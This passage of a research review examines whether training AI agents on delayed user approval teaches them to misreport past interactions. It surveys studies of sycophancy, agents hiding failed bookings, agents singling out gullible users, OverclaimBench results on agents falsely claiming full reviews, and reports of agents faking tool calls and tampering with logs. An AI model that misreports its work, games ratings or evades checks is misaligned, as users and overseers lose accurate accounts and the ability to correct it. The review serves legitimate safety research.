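| Meta AI, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | A predicted "Love" reaction | None once the reward model exists | No | Yes, up to ten turns |
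| RLHI, Jin and colleagues | Replies that fit the user's feedback or persona | Until the next message | No | Yes, plus a summary of the user's history |
| Cursor Tab, Jain | Accepted suggestions | Moments | No | Yes, the user sees the code |
| Composer in live use, Jackson and colleagues | Users' responses to edits | Up to an hour, with longer waits planned | Possibly, in the agent's report | If the user looks at the code |
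| Composer 2 on practice tasks, Cursor | Correct, concise, well-engineered code | Until the run ends | No, its summaries are for the agent | Yes, the final code |
| App tasks, Ma and colleagues | Checks passed | Until the turn or run ends | No | Yes, the state of the apps |
| Stored preferences, Hao and colleagues | The tone of the user's next message | Until the next message | No, but stored notes shape the reply | Barely, a rule matches words and topics |

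None of these combines a delay of days, a recap to the user and a reward that covers the recap. The hindsight training by Liang and colleagues doesn't either, since it simulates the outcome and collects the rating immediately.

### Rewards for keeping users

None of the practices in the table rewards retention, whether a user is still using the product some weeks later. How widely companies use it privately is unknown. Retention would be an attractive reward because it needs no questionnaire, covers every user, and affects a company's income. It is also the most natural example of a single reward for a whole account.

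Whether the traveller comes back depends partly on how she thinks the assistant treated her. If she blames it for the fee, she may try a competitor. A recap that presents the fee as her own choice could keep her as a customer. If the company then trains on everything the agent wrote to her that month, the recap gets credit for her return, even if she never gives or thinks about a rating.

Retention would be a weak signal. Suppose 60% of users return the following month and false recaps raise this to 61%. By the same calculation as before, a company would need about 19,000 users in each group to distinguish the two rates by two standard errors. People also stop using a travel assistant when they have no trips planned, however well it served them. Retention is therefore a poor signal for training single messages, but it is usable for choosing between versions of the assistant, since a large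 product can easily put 19,000 users on each.

With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a message 150 turns before the end of the month would get a weight of about 0.0005, so the reward would train little except the agent's behavior in the last few conversations. Without discounting, the first booking and the last recap would count equally.

A user who simply stays or leaves never sees a rating screen, so the company has no obvious moment to show her the transcript beside the agent's claims. It would have to put the evidence in the recap, for example by linking "I flagged the fee" to the message where the agent supposedly did so.

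## What training on user approval has produced so far

The evidence on how training on approval affects a model comes from ratings given during a conversation, often by people who can't see everything the agent did.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who have to infer what happened from incomplete information. Training on such a rater's judgements rewards the agent for the value she infers:

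G(observed) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s))

In this expression, s is what really happened, O(s) is the part she sees, B(· | O(s)) is what she believes may have happened after seeing it, and G(s′) is the value of each possibility s′. The expression resembles the one for delayed ratings, except that she has a partial view of what happened instead of a faded memory of it.

In one example, an agent installs software and the user judges the work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. This doesn't change the log of a successful install. If the install fails, though, the log with errors hidden doesn't mention the package at all, so the user can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install it.

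Suppose, using invented values, that a successful install is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a failure that appears in the log −4 and a hidden failure −5, and that half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention the install, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the package, so she values this outcome at −0.5.

| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value the user infers |
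|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs it with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Normal logging serves the user best, but training on her judgement favours hiding errors unless she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than 80% of the time. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of the example, the agents stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

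An agent engages in "deceptive inflation" when it earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite fault is "overjustification", in which the agent gives up something of value to prove that it did well. For example, if a user assumes that no output means the agent skipped an install, the agent may produce a long log that she would rather not read. An assistant trained on delayed ratings could similarly send a traveller a tedious but accurate list of every fare it compared.

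Lang and colleagues prove that the two faults are hard to avoid. Suppose the same events always look the same to the rater, and training produces an agent that is the best by her ratings but not in reality. The trained agent must then show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly optimal agent that she would have rated lower. An agent can gain by hiding failures caused by bad luck as well as those it could have prevented.

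Their analysis leaves out recaps, in which an AI tells people how its actions turned out. An AI asset manager might, for example, falsely assure clients that their holdings are growing. The analysis assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. A modeller could include recaps by counting sent messages as part of that state, but the theory takes the rater's beliefs as given, so it can't show how far a recap would change them.

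### How quickly a rewarded falsehood spreads

The theorem describes where training ends up with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In practice, the result also depends on how strongly developers optimise and how often the model already shows the behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for agreement with users' false beliefs. Developers usually try to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model, and the ideal solution to that problem is:

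π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model writes reply y to prompt x, and r is the reward. β sets the strength of the optimisation, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The formula also applies to recaps. If every false recap scored 0.2 points more than every honest one, and β were 5, training would multiply the odds of a false recap by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. A model that wrote false recaps half the time would then write them 73% of the time, but one that wrote them 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that training would barely increase sycophancy in a model that gives one answer with high probability whatever the user believes.

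Repeated training can make an initially rare behavior common. If a company started each round of training from the previous round's model, and users never grew more suspicious, the rate would rise from 1% to 60% over five rounds.

Average ratings can also be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose nine in ten false recaps score half a point less than an honest one, and the tenth scores two points more because it is worded more convincingly. False recaps then score 0.25 points less on average. With weak optimisation (β = 0.2), training makes them rarer. With stronger optimisation (β = 1), it makes them more common, because the increase in convincing ones outweighs the decrease in the rest. A company could therefore find that users rate false recaps lower on average and still end up with more of them.

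### Four tasks with simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained models in repeated rounds, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

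| Task | Turns | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | A strong wish to gamble, drink, steal or the like | To encourage it |
| Booking | 2 | A request for tickets, a hotel or a table | To hide the failed booking |
| Advice | 2 | Doubts about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | A partisan opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

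In the therapy task, a pharmacist wanted to sell medicines from her workplace to pay for gambling, and a trained model's reply described this as only "borrowing against your future winnings". Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The user in the booking task never saw that the tool failed every time, so she was a partial observer of the kind Lang and colleagues describe. Besides falsely claiming success, the model learned two less direct tactics. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, for instance by asking for more information. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, asking whether the user was sure she wanted to go to New York in that weather. Checking the model's factual claims against the tool's record would catch the false claims of success but could easily miss the question about the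 weather.

### Words that change a later rating

In the advice task, the model comes closest to influencing a delayed rating. A typical user has heard that online bingo is a good way to relax and asks whether it is safe. After the model replies, another language model estimates the probability that she will try it, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether she does. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings in the rest of the conversation.

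The first reply affects a later rating through what the user does in between. The researchers selected conversations by their average rating across turns and trained on every reply in them, so the first reply got credit for the second rating. The model learned to play down the risks of a harmful action, and far more users took it.

A false recap would also work indirectly, through the user's memory. But the bingo player's later rating accurately reflects a good experience, whereas the traveller's would rest on a false belief about what the assistant had told her. The advice task also tested only whether a model can influence what a user does next, not what she believes about an earlier conversation. The user had no time to forget anything, and the model never described the past to her.

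### Misleading only the users who can be misled

In the main tests, harmful replies could win good ratings from every simulated user. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many real users would value a hard truth, so they also ran versions in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could get positive feedback from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while behaving properly with the vast majority of users.

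In these versions, notes on each user's character showed which users were gameable, for instance by implying that they were gullible. Follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users showed that the model could tell them apart with less information. When the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to distinguish them by colour preference, and the harmful behaviour emerged faster than with the notes about gullibility. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

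These results suggest that an agent that sends recaps could learn through training to use quite arbitrary cues to identify users who are too careless to check the transcript. A company might then see few complaints, because the users most likely to notice a false recap would receive accurate ones.

General tests might not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often hardly changed. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models' scores no longer differed from the original model's.

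### Safeguards and limits of the simulations

Mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter could see the failed tool call, and its instructions named hiding errors as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking. Filtering out false recaps could likewise leave recaps that mislead by omission.

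The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail every time, or for harmful choices to lead to better ratings. No real users took part. For evidence from people, they cite a 2024 study led by Jiaxin Wen, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

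The short conversations are a more serious limitation for the hypothesis about delayed ratings. In exploratory runs, the researchers optimised over up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. That is plausible, but no model in their experiments learned to influence a rating many steps away.

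### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on real users' approval has also contributed to sycophancy in a released product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

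Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that these users liked the new version. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, so user approval influenced the release decision as well as the training.

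By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that a large developer can mistake approval for quality, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published results for the same update without the new reward. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its accounts don't describe any cases in which the model misstated earlier conversations.

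In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure this. If it asks users to look back on past conversations and rate them, a recap could influence their ratings.

### Sycophancy in later models

More recent models vary widely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and older ones such as GPT-4o. They counted agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or challenged the user. When models were given no information about the user beyond the message itself, failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models failed in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed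 to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The lowest rates show that a commercial model can avoid this kind of sycophancy almost entirely, at least on a benchmark.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference concerned claims that the model was right to agree with.

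However, when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a product that trains on its own users' ratings, so the average across all kinds of claims may understate the risk in such a product.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from an AI judge. The judge's instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony in some runs and its opposite in others. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained towards the opposite. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to favour sycophancy; randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and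 reduced it in others.

With simulated users, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds when it was often the best way to earn a high rating, but inappropriate agreement increased slowly when the reward favoured it only indirectly. A false recap that adds a fraction of a point to a noisy delayed rating is probably closer to the second case.

Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly at 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. But most kept their answer when a user simply said it seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure.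 Every later version tested abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at similar levels of certainty.

Sycophancy can start before any reward training. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only on example replies gave in to users most often, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 family, sycophancy grew at each training stage. So developers who find sycophancy in a finished model can't assume that approval rewards caused it.

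Sycophancy might even lead a model to retract a false recap. If the traveller objects that the assistant never flagged the fee, a model that gives in easily will probably agree with her. If she wrongly remembers a warning, the same model may confirm it. In both cases the model adopts her version of events, whereas learned distortion would replace it with the agent's. A model could therefore do well on a sycophancy test and still falsely tell a user who remembers nothing that it had warned her.

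### Whether the same pressure would reach a delayed rating

In simulations, training on user approval has taught models to tell users pleasing falsehoods within a conversation. The GPT-4o episode makes it plausible that real users' ratings can push a model toward the same behavior. But no published experiment shows a model learning to misrepresent past interactions to improve a rating given days later.

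One possibility is that the pressure to earn good ratings will also affect how agents recap past interactions. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a better rating, whether that is a false booking confirmation or a false account of Monday's conversation. In the advice task, a model learned to influence a rating through a step outside its direct control. Williams and colleagues obtained these results with a simple method, and developers have a commercial incentive to find better ones.

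The other is that a false recap has too little effect on a delayed rating. The false booking confirmation raised the user's rating immediately, and the user had no way to check it. A recap adds less to the rating, has to override what the traveller remembers, and may reach her after she has seen the charge on her card. Developers also combine ratings with other rewards, and OpenAI's main reward had limited sycophancy until other changes weakened it. OpenAI also reversed its update within days, although flattery is easier to notice than a false recap that users believe.

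The argument that the path is too weak is strongest for an agent that would have to prepare on Monday for a rating on Thursday, because the ten-step runs did not show this kind of influence even over much shorter spans. The argument is weaker for a recap sent just before the rating. The user may have waited three days, but in training the recap can be as close to the reward as the false booking confirmation was. The main difference is that the user saw the original conversation and may remember it.

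## False statements in agents' reports of their own work

Coding agents already send users a report just before the users judge the work. A developer hands over a task, comes back later and reads the agent's account of what it changed and tested. She usually hasn't watched the agent work, so she is even less able to spot a false statement than the traveller, who took part in the conversation. But the software logs the commands the agent ran and the files it opened, so researchers can check the report against the log. Work reports therefore provide the best current data on how often agents misdescribe their work. They provide little evidence about fading memory, because the developer normally reads the report soon after the work ends.

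### Comparing reports with logs

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test suite that counts overclaims, such as an agent's statement that it read a file it never opened. Counting them requires no guess about the agent's intent and doesn't depend on the quality of its work, so an agent that skips half the files but admits skipping them has not overclaimed.

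In each of the five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Two tasks use documents (a software team's backlog and a set of 240 mathematical proofs). The other three use code and consist of a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts included an instruction to report how the agent had scoped its review, and put no pressure on it to hide anything. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, which kept the setting close to ordinary use. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

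A program measured coverage by looking for lines that occur in only one file of the collection. It counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one of that file's unique lines. This is lenient, since an agent got credit for a long file after seeing one line of it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's brief alongside the lists of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs into explicit overclaims, omissions (the brief didn't disclose the gap) and admissions.

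Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, so 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The models differed a good deal in how they misled.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
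|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
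| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Opus 5 misled users least often, but it made a false claim each time. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim and usually just didn't mention the gap. If only false statements were counted, Grok-4.6 would rank as the most honest of the twelve models, although three-quarters of its incomplete reviews gave the user no hint that anything was missing.

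Agents claimed to have reviewed all the material about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of it as in runs where they had read nearly all of it.

The false claims also concealed missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects they could have found, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial. A missed defect of this kind might surface weeks later, so a delayed rating could penalise the failure but an immediate one could not.

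In a second experiment, with six of the models and 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents (other copies of a model that work under the main agent) or forbade it. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. But incomplete reviews became less likely to come with a warning, and the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user would still be better off with delegation, because far fewer reviews were incomplete and misleading reviews fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%.

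These rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus. Five tasks are also a small sample, however often each model repeats them.

### Why the log has to be part of the check

In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign off. When the model approved the proof, its report often restated the flawed step in corrected form without mentioning the change. Someone who read only the report would see a valid argument and a claim that the model had checked the proof line by line. They would have to compare the report with the original file to notice the error.

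A checker with access to the log can still miss many unfaithful claims if it isn't told what to look for. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a set of reports with their logs and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. A version that used the researchers' list of typical errors flagged 87.0%, with fewer false alarms.

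A developer could use such a detector to set rewards in training, but agents would still receive the full reward for false claims it missed. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

### Reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't measure how often false reports reach people in normal use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents across 1,639 software projects. A language model extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied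 that all ten parts were in place, but the feature then failed because the database lacked a required column.

That percentage is a share of complaints, not of reports or sessions. It comes to about 3,600 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. It leaves out every false report that the developer didn't notice or fixed without complaining.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share that involved misreporting rose, which does not necessarily mean that false reports became more frequent. For example, if episodes halved and the share went from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall by more than a third. The rise in the share is also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyze code editors and command-line tools separately. Command-line sessions make up more of the later data and have a higher rate of misreporting (26.66%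 of episodes, against 20.36% in editors), which may explain part of the rise.

Yang and colleagues sampled reports whether or not anyone had objected to them, so their study did not rely on complaints. They randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied some of Tang and colleagues' data, and kept one work report from each where possible. One researcher compared each report with the log that preceded it, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

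"Unfaithful" is a wider term than "overclaim" and covers both claims that the log contradicts and claims that go further than the log can support. In one case an agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line listing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. The 37.24% is a share of reports, so a long report with one unfaithful claim among many good ones counts as unfaithful.

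Yang and colleagues built a second dataset to see what kinds of false claims agents make. They started from 1,221 of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and kept only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. Models often give in to users whether or not the users are right, so an admission alone would be poor evidence that a claim was false. The researchers also checked the logs, and set aside 56 of 395 claims because the logs didn't show whether they were false.

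Of the remaining 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported an observation (13.3%), credited work to the wrong file or version (8.3%) or gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%). Some claims fell into more than one group. Many of the overstatements were about real work. One agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the contribution the user was waiting for hadn't changed.

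We can't tell from these 339 claims how often false reports overstate success in general, because of how the researchers chose them. Tang and colleagues' category already consisted mainly of premature claims of success, and users caught every claim in the set. Training on ratings would favour false claims that users believe, which the set excludes by design.

The set includes some field evidence on what happens when users catch agents making false claims about their work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages while dealing with these claims, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first raised the problem, the rate was still 30.71%. Handling a false claim took a median of three user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

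Much of that dissatisfaction may have come from software that still didn't work. Users would probably have complained about a failed upload even if the agent had reported it honestly. None of these studies compared users who received an honest report of a failure with users who received a false one, so they don't isolate the effect of the false claim.

### What developers measure

Developers have begun to test their own models for false reports and to publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's testing at release. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests named "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and its *GPT-6.2 System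 Card* (2026), from November, has a section on "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that prevents an agent from finishing its task.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is the same fault as the omissions in OverclaimBench, and it suggests that false reports may not disappear as models improve. But the comparison is between finished models, so it can't show which change in data or training was responsible.

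Anthropic's September results for Claude Opus 5.5 are harder to relate to agents' reports of their work. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios of many kinds. Anthropic also widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones, where the only honest report is an admission of failure. Anthropic describes an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" in that model's card. That finding is about how the model responds when instructed to assert something it knows to be false, whereas nobody told the agents in OverclaimBench to claim anything.

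Any such test can underestimate how often agents overclaim if models are more honest when they suspect they are being tested. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a news report on an OpenAI article from December, says that the company's fixed tests check whether agents conceal obstacles, and that models can learn to spot test patterns and adjust their answers to score well. Smyth and colleagues tried to make their test harder to recognise by using natural prompts and ordinary tools.

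### Why agents might report work they did not do

One innocent explanation is that the early part of the agent's log no longer fits into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Smyth and colleagues made this less likely by choosing collections that fit into every proprietary model's window. The largest took up 76% of the smallest window, and the others at most 27%. But an agent's notes and repeated searches also take up space, and a model can overlook text that is still in its window.

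Delegation can also make the main agent lose track of what has been read, because it may see only a subagent's summary. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But 80.7% of incomplete reviews were still misleading in runs where the researchers banned subagents, so delegation can't explain those.

Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all episodes in real sessions to lost context. But they couldn't determine the cause in 48.17% of misreporting cases, so lost context could explain more than 4.30% of misreporting.

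Agents may also make false reports because they imitate people. Programmers tend to write up a change once it works, so much of the text that models learn from probably describes work that succeeded. A model could therefore learn to end its reports with "all tests pass" even when some tests failed. The corrected proofs fit this explanation, since the model seems to have reproduced the argument it predicted instead of checking the one in the file. None of these studies tested imitation directly, but it matters for the hypothesis because it would produce errors in the agent's favour even if training didn't reward them.

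There is better evidence that automated graders have rewarded false claims. In an account cited by Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful for its o3 model's false statements about its own actions. Yang and colleagues describe two more cases from training. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of an agent's commands, learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate. In the SALMON project, an assistant learned to add statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, and it did so until the researchers added a rule against it.

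False reports don't fool every grader. In one test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. False reports would be most likely to earn a reward when they make specific claims and the grader can't or doesn't check the log.

Reward training could also lead a model to make false reports even if no grader ever rewarded one. Smyth and colleagues point out that if training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish every time, "do the work and report it" and "report that the work is done" would have earned the same rewards. The model might have learned the second, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks, where it might report work it hadn't finished.

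Training on user approval is the explanation for false reports closest to the hypothesis, but it has the least support in these studies. It did produce false reports in the failed-booking experiment, which used simulated users. Coding agents, however, learn largely from tests and automated graders, which could produce the same reports without users. The dissatisfaction data suggest that users give lower ratings when they catch a false claim, but nobody has measured how they rate work when they miss one.

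Whatever the cause, how often agents already make false claims matters for training on delayed ratings, because reward training increases a common behaviour much faster than a rare one. In the earlier example, one round of training raised a model's rate of false recaps from 50% to 73%, and the agents in OverclaimBench already made false claims in about half of their incomplete reviews. The example applies to them only if an agent that overclaims about files would also misstate a conversation, which no one has tested. It might not, because the user took part in the conversation, and the agent could have learned to exaggerate only about work that nobody watched.

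### Tests that separate learned distortion from error

Four tests would help to distinguish learned distortion from ordinary mistakes. The table compares them with what the three studies did.

| Test | Smyth and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the errors favour the agent? | Counted only overstated coverage | No category for understated work | Counted only errors that users objected to |
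| Do they grow during reward training? | Finished models only | Not tested | A trend over months, not over training |
| Do they depend on who will rate? | Same prompt in every run | Not tested | Not tested |
| Do they persist with the record in view? | Largely yes | In some cases | Often unclear |

**Do the errors favour the agent?** The three studies can't show whether the errors are biased, because none of them counted errors that make the agent look worse, such as a report that it skipped a file it had read. OverclaimBench couldn't have detected such errors, because it classified every run that accessed all the files as complete, whatever the agent wrote.

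Smyth and colleagues could get a first answer from the runs they already have by counting how many briefs called the review partial in the 19.3% of runs, about 220, where the agent read every line. Including every run in which the agent touched all the files would be a mistake, because in 17.8% of those it read less than half of the lines, and an agent that admitted to skimming would have been telling the truth. If agents wrongly reported gaps about as often as they wrongly denied them, carelessness would be enough to explain the errors. If agents almost never wrongly reported gaps, the errors would tend to favor the agent, though imitation could still be the reason.

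The definition of learned distortion requires testing whether false statements increase during reward training. Researchers could save copies of a model at several points in training and give each copy the same tasks. They would also need a comparison model trained without the reward in question, since false reports might increase simply because the model learned to write longer reports. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming is beyond the scope of their work.

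OpenAI partly ran this test in reverse when it tried to fix o3's false claims. It trained models on tasks they couldn't complete, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced false claims. The result supports the view that rewards affect honesty in reports, but the improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to every kind of task. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that work, were misleading.

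**Do false statements depend on what the rater can see?** Researchers could tell an agent either that its rater will read only the report or that she will also have the log. Expecting a check might make any agent work harder, so the work has to stay the same. The simplest way to do this is to give the agent a finished log and ask only for the report. Yang and colleagues propose a similar design for evaluating reports, in which evaluators compare an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much, all of the same log. If an agent made more false claims about the same log when told the rater wouldn't see it, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the increase.

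A negative result would be weaker evidence, because training could have made an agent exaggerate to everyone. An agent might also tamper with the log if it expects someone to read it. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to game a test, some agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

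**Do they persist with the record in view?** OverclaimBench nearly meets this test, since the agent's tool calls were normally in the text it was working from. So do some of Yang and colleagues' cases. In one, an agent reported 14 unfinished to-do items when a directory listing in its own log showed ten. Overstating the number of unfinished items did nothing to flatter the agent, so the test isn't sufficient by itself.

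A stricter version would give the agent a list of the unopened files just before it writes its report. Similarly, the traveller's assistant would be given the full booking conversation and then asked for a recap. If it still wrote that it had flagged the fee, a missing record could not explain the false claim.

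## Stored memories and summaries of earlier conversations

In ordinary use, an assistant that recaps a booking three days later may not have access to the original conversation. If the traveller booked on Monday and opens a new chat on Thursday, the assistant depends on what its memory feature saved. The recap can then be false because the saved note was wrong, even if the assistant repeats it accurately.

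### How a memory feature works

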